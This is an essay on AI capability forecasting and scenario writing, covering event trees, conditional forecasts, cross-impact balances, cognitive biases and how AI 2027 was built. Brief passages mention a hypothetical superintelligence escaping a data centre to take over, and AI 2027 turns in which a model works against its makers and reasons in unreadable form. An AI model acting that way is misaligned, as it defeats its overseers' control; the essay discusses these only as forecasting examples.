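METR's findings at Anthropic support the opposite view, since METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its claim of a twofold acceleration covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which Naam expects AI to look best. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Naam calls irresponsible. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other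 inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, though other kinds of spending still could.

This dispute affects the likelihood ratio used to estimate the chance of a jump. If benchmark scores can surge while daily work improves slowly, a surge is weak evidence of a jump in useful capability. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, because an agent can do some long tasks under human direction and still fail one in five short tasks.

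### How far the record reaches

Nearly all of these forecasts looked ahead two years or less, and Sarma and colleagues found that no forecast of AGI itself has resolved. An analysis they cite examined 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether the views of AI researchers, who know the technology, or superforecasters, who know how to forecast, should count for more on AGI. The experts' better results on recent benchmarks are only a modest argument in their favour.

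Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates had moved closer in a single year, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the same definition can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. A survey median of 2054 for a mathematical breakthrough was too imprecise to plan around even before OpenAI's announcement.

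Forecasting remains difficult even with mathematical models. Some models start from estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by several orders of magnitude, and few independent researchers have tried to reproduce the models' results. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law predicted that the number of components on a chip would double regularly, and chip makers helped keep it true by treating it as a target.

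Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how a forecast changes if something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will lead most of the research at some company by the end of next year, and the chance of a capability jump in the following year is 20 percent if that happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall probability of a jump is 0.3 × 20 plus 0.7 × 5, or 9.5 percent. A government that has the conditional figures, and not just the 9.5 percent, knows to check at the end of next year whether AI leads most of the research, and can then plan for either a 20 percent or a 5 percent chance of a jump.

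## Writing a scenario whose turns follow from stated conditions

A conditional forecast, such as a 20 percent chance of a jump if AI leads most of a company's research, gives a writer a condition for a turn in the scenario and a measure of how much that condition matters. The writer still has to explain how the condition leads to the jump.

Dramatists have long had the same problem. In the *Poetics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked for reversals that the audience does not expect but that follow from earlier events. In one of his examples, from *Oedipus the King*, a messenger tries to free Oedipus from the fear that he will marry his mother by telling him that the woman who raised him was not his real mother. This leads Oedipus to discover that he has already married his real mother.

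Aristotle mainly cared whether a turn convinced the audience, and he advised poets to prefer a convincing impossibility to an unconvincing possibility. A forecaster can't do that, because the earlier conditions also have to make the turn probable, to a degree that the writer states. That degree can be well below 50 percent. A turn that has a 5 percent chance in general and a 28 percent chance once its conditions hold is well grounded, even though it usually won't happen.

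Many scenarios don't meet even Aristotle's requirement. In Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalls a contest for alternatives to *AI 2027* that drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. Kokotajlo thought this was possible but marked the entry down as unrealistic. If nothing earlier in a story makes such a takeover more likely, readers can't tell why it happens then rather than on any other day.

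### What to write down for each turn

Suppose a scenario for 2027 includes a new model whose time horizon is ten times that of the previous record holder, which came out three months before. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold rise should take a little over 13 months, so the model arrives about ten months ahead of the trend. These numbers, and all the probabilities given below for this example, are assumptions.

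Before writing the scene, the writer fills in six entries.

| Entry | In this example |
|---|---|
| Prior condition | Developers have plenty of training tasks that take people weeks and that software can grade |
| Cause | Training on these tasks cuts the error rate per step to about a tenth, which makes the chains a model can finish about ten times as long |
| Trigger | A developer finishes such a model and releases it |
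| Rival continuations | The tasks exist but reliability falls short; the developer keeps the model in-house; a new memory method brings the same gain without the tasks |
| Observable signs | Developers buy or build long tasks; agents repair more of their own errors; partial scores rise on week-long jobs |
| Probability of the turn, given the condition | 28 percent |

The cause explains why the turn can happen, and the trigger explains why it happens when it does. Asking what would happen without the trigger helps show how much the turn depends on it. If three other developers could release a similar model a few months later, the turn hardly depends on any one developer. A turn that depends on a single engineer having an idea in March should have a much lower probability.

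Rival continuations are the easiest entry to neglect, because the writer already knows which way the story will go. One test is to write a page of the best rival from the same starting point. If it reads just as well, the stated conditions favour the turn only weakly, and the writer should find stronger conditions or lower the probability.

### Event trees

An event tree starts from one situation and splits at each uncertain step, with a probability on every branch. Engineers have used such trees since the 1970s to study nuclear reactor accidents. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

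In the example, suitable tasks exist with probability 0.6. If they exist, per-step reliability passes the needed level with probability 0.4. If both happen, the developer releases the model within the year with probability 0.7. The probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The rise can also come about by a second route, a new memory method that lets a model keep track of long jobs. To avoid counting any case twice, the tree includes this route only where suitable tasks are missing. (Where they exist, better memory would be one of the ways for reliability to pass the needed level, so the 0.4 already covers it.)

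| Suitable tasks? | What follows | Released within the year? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.6) | Reliability passes the needed level (0.4) | Yes (0.7) | **0.168** |
| Yes (0.6) | Reliability passes the needed level (0.4) | No (0.3) | 0.072 |
| Yes (0.6) | Reliability falls short (0.6) | – | 0.360 |
| No (0.4) | A memory method brings the same gain (0.125) | Yes (0.7) | **0.035** |
| No (0.4) | A memory method brings the same gain (0.125) | No (0.3) | 0.015 |
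| No (0.4) | No such method works (0.875) | – | 0.350 |

The probabilities of the six endings add up to 1. The tenfold rise happens in the two bold rows, which have a total probability of 0.203, or about 20 percent. A scenario in which the rise comes through training tasks has a probability of only 0.168, because it leaves out the memory route. If the writer also names one of four equally likely developers and one of four equally likely quarters, the scenario's probability drops to about 1 percent, although the probability of the rise is unchanged.

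Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Over the whole tree, reliability passes the needed level in 24 percent of cases. Using that figure in place of the 40 percent would count the possible shortage of tasks twice and give 10 percent for the route instead of 17.

The 20 percent estimate depends most on the weakest guess, which is reliability. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of suitable tasks raises the estimate to 22 percent, adding them to the chance of a release raises it to 23, and adding them to the chance of reliability raises it to 24 or 25. The base rate offers a rough check. The illustrative prior used earlier for a jump in the ECI, 5 percent per half-year, comes to about 10 percent for a year. Although that prior is for a different measure, an author whose tree gives twice the base rate should reconsider the 0.4. Replacing it with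 0.15 would bring the tree's estimate down to about 10 percent too.

Event trees fail mainly by leaving out routes that nobody thought of. *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention* (2022) calls such trees the simplest possible approach to causal reasoning. They can express some causal claims that the usual causal diagrams cannot, such as a cause that matters only in certain circumstances, but few people use them. One likely reason is their size, since ten yes-or-no steps would give up to 1,024 endings and hardly anyone has a considered opinion about each of them.

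### Conditional trees

Forecasters do not need to work through the whole tree if they can find the few questions whose answers would change their minds most. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They asked experts to build small networks of questions that should resolve early and provide information about a question that resolves much later.

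The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. According to *Conditional Trees* (2024), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then invited the public to forecast this question and the four nearer ones that the study had found most informative. People could also estimate the distant risk both if a nearer event happened and if it did not.

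Forecasters can choose between questions by comparing how much each answer would reduce their uncertainty about the distant event. One common measure of this uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the event's probability. It is largest when p is 50 percent and zero when the outcome is certain. A question is worth asking if its answer would reduce this uncertainty a lot on average.

| Nearer question | Chance of yes | Tenfold rise if yes | Tenfold rise if no | Average cut in uncertainty |
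|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do suitable tasks exist by spring? | 60% | 28% | 9% | 5.5% |
| Does a model trained on them reach the needed reliability by autumn? | 24% | 70% | 5% | 48% |

By this measure, the question about reliability is almost nine times as useful. But its answer comes later, and possibly only the developer will know it. A government that needs several months to prepare may therefore benefit more from the lower-scoring question.

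*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write such questions, uses data from a forecasting platform that records the probability before and after a question resolves. The data cover only the answer that came, so a good question can look poor. In the example, the reliability question resolves no about three times out of four, which moves the forecast by only 16 points, while a yes would move it by 50.

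*Probability trees and the value of a single intervention* stresses that reducing uncertainty is an improvement only if it favours the true hypothesis. Suppose the tasks exist by spring but reliability is never achieved. The forecaster would have been right to raise the forecast from 20 to 28 percent on seeing the tasks, even though this moved it further from the truth.

Conditional questions also show where people disagree. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown of a problem with your own probabilities, since it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one. A second forecaster might also reach 20 percent by ignoring the memory route and judging the tasks very likely (0.9), a release very likely (0.9) and reliability unlikely (0.25). The two forecasts agree today, but if the tasks appear, the first rises to 28 percent and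 the second only to 22 or 23.

The weakness of conditional trees is that people's own beliefs determine which questions count as informative. If the experts in FRI's study share a mistaken picture of how AI could cause a catastrophe, the indicators they rate as most informative will reflect that mistake, and the question about the catastrophe itself may not resolve until 2100.

### Cross-impact balances

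A scenario usually makes several claims, and some of them may conflict. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, is a method for finding consistent combinations. Experts choose a few factors, list the possible states of each, and score how strongly every state promotes or hinders every other, usually from −3 to +3.

The matrix below uses invented scores and three factors: whether reliability on long tasks is high or low, whether spending on AI rises or stays flat, and whether developers release new models promptly or after a delay. Each score shows how strongly the state on the left promotes the state at the top. Reversing the sign gives the score for the opposite of the state at the top.

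| If this is so | High reliability | Rising spending | Prompt release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | – | +2 | −1 |
| Low reliability | – | −2 | +1 |
| Rising spending | +2 | – | +2 |
| Flat spending | −2 | – | 0 |
| Prompt release | 0 | +1 | – |
| Delayed release | 0 | −2 | – |

To test a combination, one adds up the scores that its other states give to each factor. For example, one combination has high reliability, rising spending and delayed release. High reliability gives prompt release a score of −1 and rising spending gives it +2, for a total of +1. The total favours prompt release, so a scenario with delayed release contradicts its own assumptions.

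Only two of the eight combinations pass on all three factors. Both include prompt release, one with high reliability and rising spending, the other with low reliability and flat spending. The method is good at finding clusters of states that support one another, and at spotting scenarios that combine the exciting parts of two different futures.

It doesn't give probabilities. Both surviving combinations are consistent, but one could be ten times as likely as the other. The result may also depend on a single score. If we think a highly reliable model would worry its developer more, and change the −1 to −3, the locked-away model becomes consistent and the version with a prompt release fails. A writer should therefore vary the doubtful scores before discarding a story.

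### Working backwards, and imagining failure

Planners often start from an outcome and ask what would have to happen first. This method, called backcasting, is a good way to find conditions. Someone who starts from a tenfold rise in the time horizon soon sees that it would require long training tasks, which someone extending a trend line might never consider.

Working backwards is a bad way to estimate a probability, because it finds only conditions that lead to the outcome. In the tree above, suitable tasks are present in 83 percent of the cases that end in a tenfold rise, but only 28 percent of the cases with suitable tasks end in a tenfold rise. A writer who works backwards sees the first figure and can easily mistake it for the second. The writer can avoid this mistake by asking, at each condition, what else could follow from it.

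Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, looked for "predetermined elements", consequences that are almost certain because their causes have already happened. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can predict that towns far downstream will flood some days later. A scenario can treat such elements as fixed and branch only on what is uncertain.

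In AI, the nearest equivalents are chips that developers have ordered and data centres that are almost complete. In *AI 2027*, for example, data centres under construction in late 2025 make a much larger training run possible later. The usual mistake is to assume that a finished data centre determines what the resulting model will be able to do, when it determines only how much computing power the developer can use.

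Once a draft exists, a team can run a premortem, in which members imagine that the plan or forecast has failed and write down why. For the example, the instruction might read, "It is January 2028. No model achieved a tenfold rise. Explain what happened."

Supporters of the premortem often cite an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. The researchers asked people to explain past and future events whose outcomes were either certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for certain outcomes, and more of these reasons described specific actions. Setting the event in the past rather than the future made little difference by itself. The premortem's instruction should therefore present the failure as a fact rather than ask what might go wrong.

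The experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were right. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the premortem, therefore overstated the result when he described it as a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. A premortem produces a longer list of reasons, but someone still has to judge how likely each one is.

The list can still be useful. In the example, a team might realise that a model could achieve the tenfold rise but nobody could confirm it, because the tests had run out of hard tasks. The tree has no branch for that outcome. If there is a 10 percent chance that a rise couldn't be confirmed, the probability of a *confirmed* rise falls from 20 to 18 percent.

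### How *AI 2027* and its forerunner were written

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that authors usually know the ending first and arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued in this way to 2026. The piece grew out of a workshop exercise and took him, at a rough guess, two months of half-time work.

One turn in *What 2026 looks like* follows the pattern set out above fairly well. In the scenario's 2025, AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Developers achieve this by building large pre-trained models into a bigger system and training the whole system through play. In 2026 the same technique finally makes AI assistants useful for serious work. The condition and the cause both come before the turn, though Kokotajlo gave the turn no probability. He also admitted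 that at numerous points he kept a step that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better.

In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo described each year as his best guess at a plausible continuation, not a confident prediction of every detail. This method is biased against jumps. If a jump has a 20 percent chance each year, a writer who always chooses the most likely continuation will write four years without one, even though the chance of at least one jump in that time is 59 percent. To include jumps at the right rate, the writer has to branch the story or decide some steps by rolling dice.

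*AI 2027* used the same forward method with far more labour. Kokotajlo told Sun that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024. The team backed the story with separate forecasts, including forecasts of computing power and the date of the first superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding job at an AI company as well as its best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Forecasters from FutureSearch, an outside company, made their own estimates for some of these.

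When the AI Futures Project team reached the strangest part of 2027 in its scenario, it stopped to run war games, also called tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. An exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, according to the project's *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction.

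These games are good at producing moves that no single writer would think of. In one of them, players asked their AI systems to build reliable lie detectors for people, an idea nobody on the team had considered before. Leaders could then check whether the other side was keeping a treaty, which made treaties easier to agree on. But a president also used the machines to test the loyalty of officials, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The games can't supply probabilities, however. A few have ended in a world war, but that share reflects who was playing and how the organisers set up the game as much as the world itself.

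Several turns in *AI 2027* have conditions that the authors state in advance or explain in a note.

| Turn | Stated conditions | Rival continuations the authors describe |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the model Agent-2 (February 2027) | Spies have been inside the company for years, and its security cannot stop a determined state | China steals the earlier model, or waits until security is too good |
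| Models begin to reason without writing text (March 2027) | Better techniques, and a larger share of training after the initial phase, make this worth its cost | Models use an artificial language, or keep reasoning in readable English |
| The first superhuman coder (March 2027) | Time horizons keep growing at an increasing rate | The same progress takes up to about five times as long, or a fifth of the time |
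| A committee decides whether to stop using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Tests suggest the model is working against its makers, someone leaks the memo, and a Chinese rival is two months behind | The company races on, or it slows down |

The theft is the best prepared of these turns. In the story's mid-2026 section, China's leaders expect to succeed only once, so they have to choose between stealing a model early and waiting for a better one. By the time the theft happens, the reader knows why it is possible and why it comes then. The note on reasoning without text is also unusually careful. The authors explain why companies had not yet adopted it, what they expect to change by April 2027, and what else might fill the same role in the story if that change doesn't happen. They add that the story would differ in important ways, and be more hopeful, if models kept reasoning in readable English.

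Other turns have less support in the stated conditions. In late 2026 the leading company releases a model ten times cheaper than its predecessor and leaves its competitors far behind, but the scenario includes hardly any explanation of how the company cut the cost.

None of the turns in the table has a stated probability given its conditions. The superhuman coder comes closest, because a supporting forecast gives a range of dates for it. When they published, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so they thought the coder was more likely than not to arrive after the date in the story. They also say they are very uncertain how long a time horizon such a coder would need. Even if the stated condition came true, a reader might therefore not know whether to expect the turn.

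"AI 2027" limits the size of its jump. In March 2027 the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns from coding. By June its algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because algorithms account for about half of that progress and computing power still grows at its normal rate.

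Kokotajlo thinks events are extremely unlikely to follow *AI 2027* exactly. He would like other people to add branches where they first disagree. If two people have written dated scenarios, they can find where their stories diverge and know when events should show which of them was right.

### Writing several scenarios at once

A set of scenarios shows from the start that events could unfold in different ways. In the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Such a set is easy to remember and covers the whole range of speeds, but a reader learns less about how one condition changes the effect of another.

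The usual way to include several conditions is to list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and combine them. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, shows how quickly the number of combinations grows. Three dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine scenarios, which a person can still think through one at a time. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield's factors produced 486 combinations, so they examined each factor separately. This takes less work but hides how the factors interact. For example, AGI arriving early might be welcome if safety turns out to be easy and disastrous if it is hard.

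Kilian and colleagues considered 14 factors, which could be combined in more than 15 million ways. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can be no better as predictions than the expert forecasts they are based on.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a simpler procedure. Its team listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent. It phrased each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that made no sense together, discarded every scenario containing them, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race between the United States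 and China without automated AI research, because it thought neither government would otherwise see AI as urgent enough to race over.

Some of CFG's stories share an opening and diverge at a distinctive event. In two of them, a developer completes a very large training run in 2027. In *A Bright Winter*, the run brings little improvement and nobody trains a larger model the next year. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, the same run does more to automate AI research, but cyberattacks then hold back further progress. The size of the training run alone does not decide what happens in these stories. The team had also assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but expert reviewers described a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings.

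CFG decided against attaching probabilities to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. The choice is defensible for that purpose, but readers may treat the number of scenarios of each kind as a measure of probability. Take-off is one of CFG's five groups of scenarios, but that does not make a take-off 20 percent likely. The team also left out some combinations for reasons other than improbability. It dropped powerful open models without large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy. A sudden leap from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month was among the original 25 factors but not among the nine, so the set does not systematically compare worlds with and without such a leap.

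*AI 2027* gives detailed causes for one path and two endings, while CFG's set covers a wider range with less detail about each turn. A writer with limited time can combine the two approaches by drawing a small event tree and then writing a page or two for each of its most likely endings. In the tenfold example, the most likely ending, at 36 percent, looks exactly like the jump in its first months, but the models never become reliable enough even though developers have the long training tasks.

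## Testing whether a scenario is probable or only convincing

In the event tree, the story in which training tasks lead to a tenfold rise in the time horizon is less than half as likely as the story in which reliability falls short. Many readers may still think the jump is more likely, because its story is more exciting and shows them a cause followed by its effect without showing them the tree.

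### A cause makes its effect seem more likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether professional forecasters commit the conjunction fallacy when a scenario adds a cause to an outcome. Their 115 participants, recruited at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, both in 1983.

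The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension with an invasion. These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The estimate should have fallen when the invasion was added, but it more than tripled. The inconsistency is even larger if we assume that half of all possible suspensions would happen without an invasion. The 0.47 percent estimate would then imply a 0.94 percent chance of a suspension from any cause, almost seven times the forecasters' estimate of 0.14 percent.

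Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would seem quite likely, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen.

Adding a cause had a smaller effect when forecasters considered a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption. They gave the fall a probability of 0.22 percent by itself and 0.36 percent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Anyone who thinks about falling consumption probably thinks of prices anyway, so mentioning them adds less. In other experiments, a cause raised the judged probability most when it was reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing to come to mind. A good plot twist has the same qualities, so a writer who looks for surprising but well-motivated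 turns may choose the ones that mislead readers most.

Scenarios also make long plans look more likely to succeed than they are. If a plan has seven steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan has only a 48 percent chance. Every event in a story of success is likely, but a story of failure has to include an unlikely one, so readers may find success more believable even though failure is slightly more probable.

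### Is it only the wording?

People who make this mistake may have understood the question differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible.

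To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer students made the error, but 57 percent still did. The wording therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. It explains the forecasters' answers even less well because each group saw only one statement, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. People who never read about an invasion of Poland had no reason to take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

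The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a related objection. He argued that many errors about probability disappear when the question is about frequencies, according to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When students were asked instead how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25 percent made this error, and only 11 percent did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

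This is a good reason for a reviewer to ask about frequencies. For example, the reviewer could ask, "Out of 100 possible versions of 2027 that start from today's conditions, how many contain a tenfold rise? How many contain one that comes from training tasks?" However, the experiments with frequencies used surveys, where people had 100 actual men to think about. It is unclear whether imagined versions of 2027 would help as much.

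A stronger objection is that the forecasters who read about Poland saw a possible cause that the others may not have considered. If it was a good one, they were right to give a higher estimate, and the others' estimate was too low because they hadn't thought of it. This can't explain the Linda problem, where everyone saw both statements. But a reviewer who finds two inconsistent estimates for scenarios shouldn't assume that the one for the detailed story is wrong.

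### Probabilities that add up to more than one

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such inconsistencies, called support theory. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between descriptions of events. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

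*support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)*

Tversky and Koehler argue that splitting a description into parts, or unpacking it, usually increases its total support, because each part reminds people of something they had overlooked. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58 percent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent.

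Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "a jump" and 4 for "no jump", which gives the jump a probability of 20 percent. A scenario writer then describes three ways a jump could happen, and the reader gives each a support of 0.6. This raises the total support for a jump to 1.8 and its probability to 31 percent. If the writer also describes three ways a jump could fail to happen, and each gets a support of 2, the probability falls to 23 percent. These values are assumed, but the example shows why a reviewer should check whether a writer has unpacked one side much more than the other.

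Experts also overestimate the probability of scenarios they have imagined in detail. In exercises reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan consider possible futures for those countries, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and work through in detail how each could happen. As they did so, the specialists raised their probabilities for most of the futures. The totals went well above one, although only one of the futures could happen for each country.

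The exercises did the most harm to the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They could see how almost any story might come true, and gave too much probability to too many of them. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were less willing to take seriously any story that didn't fit that idea.

If an expert gives four mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 50, 40, 40 and 30 percent, dividing each by the total of 160 gives about 31, 25, 25 and 19 percent. The probabilities now add up to 100 percent, but their relative sizes haven't changed. If the expert spent an hour imagining one outcome and five minutes on the others, that outcome will probably still have too large a share.

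### Explaining or imagining an outcome

Explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even if nobody claims it happened. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read the case history of a real patient and explain an event from the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Some knew from the start that the event was hypothetical, and others learned this only after explaining it. Both groups then judged the event more likely than did people who had not explained it.

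Imagining an outcome has a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then tended to predict the win it had imagined. A scenario writer does both for months. The writer's confidence that a development is likely is therefore poor evidence that it is, particularly if that confidence has grown during the writing.

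In experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained a second plausible outcome became less biased towards the one they had explained first. This worked even when the second outcome wasn't the exact opposite of the first, but only if it was plausible, so a weak alternative added for balance may not help.

### True forecasts that sound like science fiction

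A forecast can also seem less likely than it is because it is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked some students to imagine having an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, judged the disease more likely than students who imagined nothing. Those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, judged it less likely.

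In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the methods he had in mind, which used far more energy than they released, but within a decade Enrico Fermi's team had built a working reactor using a different process. These examples are memorable because the sceptics were wrong, and nobody keeps a similar list of sceptics who were right about failed inventions.

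The more a scenario differs from the present, the less probable it often is, because a very different world usually requires many changes. This rule fails when a few likely changes would be enough. For example, a strange world that depends on three events, each with an 80 percent chance given the previous ones, has a 51 percent chance, while an ordinary-looking world that depends on ten events, each with a 90 percent chance given the previous ones, has only a 35 percent chance. A reviewer who thinks a scenario sounds like science fiction should therefore look for an improbable step, and withdraw the objection if there isn't one.

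Always choosing the likeliest next event makes a scenario too normal, and writers who expect to be accused of science fiction have another reason to leave out shocks. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the team probably included too few shocks. He also points out that any particular shock is unlikely and would have given critics an easy target.

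### Should a scenario have a probability?

Scenario planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Many in the tradition that grew out of Shell's work prefer not to, because they worry that managers will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the others, which defeats the purpose of writing several. CFG left probabilities out of its AI scenarios for much the same reason.

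Climate researchers have argued publicly about this. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions without saying how likely they were. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves, although they knew less than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices and that scientists can't repeat the next century to count how often each path occurs. They thought a probability would therefore suggest knowledge that nobody has.

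The reply is right that such probabilities are subjective, but people still have to make decisions based on them. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* uses the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. That person might estimate a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives before graduation and go anyway. Someone who refuses to give a number and ignores AGI is, in practice, assuming that it is far away.

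Tversky and Kahneman consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but potentially very misleading as the main way of estimating it. A writer can therefore estimate the probability of an event from base rates and conditions, and use the scenario to explain what the event might involve. The probability should be given for the event and its conditions rather than for the complete story, because almost any complete story is very improbable, including one that closely resembles what eventually happens.

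### Tests for a reviewer

The simplest test is to remove decorative detail, meaning anything that could change without affecting the chance of what follows. Suppose the story about the tenfold rise also includes which company releases the model and in which quarter. If the rise happens through training tasks, assume there is a 40 percent chance that this company is responsible and a 30 percent chance that the release comes in this quarter, whichever company it is.

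| What the scenario claims | Probability |
|---|---|
| A tenfold rise, by any route | 20% |
| A tenfold rise through training tasks | 16.8% |
| The same, by the named company | 6.7% |
| The same, by the named company in the named quarter | 2% |

Some readers of the full story will find it so convincing that they give it more than 20 percent. Others will correctly multiply the probabilities of its details to get 2 percent, but wrongly conclude that a tenfold rise is that unlikely. A reviewer can find out which mistake a scenario causes by showing each version to a different group and comparing their estimates.

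Details that fail this test can stay in the scenario. The company's name, for example, may matter a great deal to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. But the reviewer should check that such details haven't made the jump seem more likely.

A more demanding test is to write the best rival continuation in as much detail as the story with the jump. In the example, this version would describe the failure of reliability, with as many named people, meetings and technical explanations. If readers of both versions think the jump is more likely, although the tree favours the failure, the writing has probably persuaded them. Ideally, someone who doubts the jump writes the rival version, because the original writer may not try very hard to make it convincing.

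Reviewers should vary each assumption behind a forecast, including both the model's numbers and its mathematical form. A forecast can look stable because every version of it uses the same doubtful curve.

Finally, a reviewer could stop the scenario just before the jump in capability and ask readers what comes next. This proposal adapts Baruch Fischhoff's research on hindsight bias, which compared people who knew how a historical episode had ended with people who did not. Some readers would see the scenario only up to the jump and divide 100 percent among several continuations, including "something else". Others would read past the jump and then say what probability they would have given it beforehand.

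Suppose readers who stopped before the jump gave it a 10 percent chance, those who read on said they would have given it 45 percent, and the writer's estimate was 28 percent. The gap between 10 and 45 would suggest that the jump seems obvious mainly because readers know it happens. The gap between 10 and 28 could mean either that the writer overestimated the jump's probability or that the writer knew about conditions the text leaves out. Ordinary readers can't determine the true probability, so this test mainly shows whether the story prepares them for the jump.

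### *AI 2027* and its critics

The main jump in *AI 2027* depends on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, found the structure of the forecasting model behind that date questionable and thought the model had little support from data.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required length at ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They gave a probability of roughly 40 percent to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

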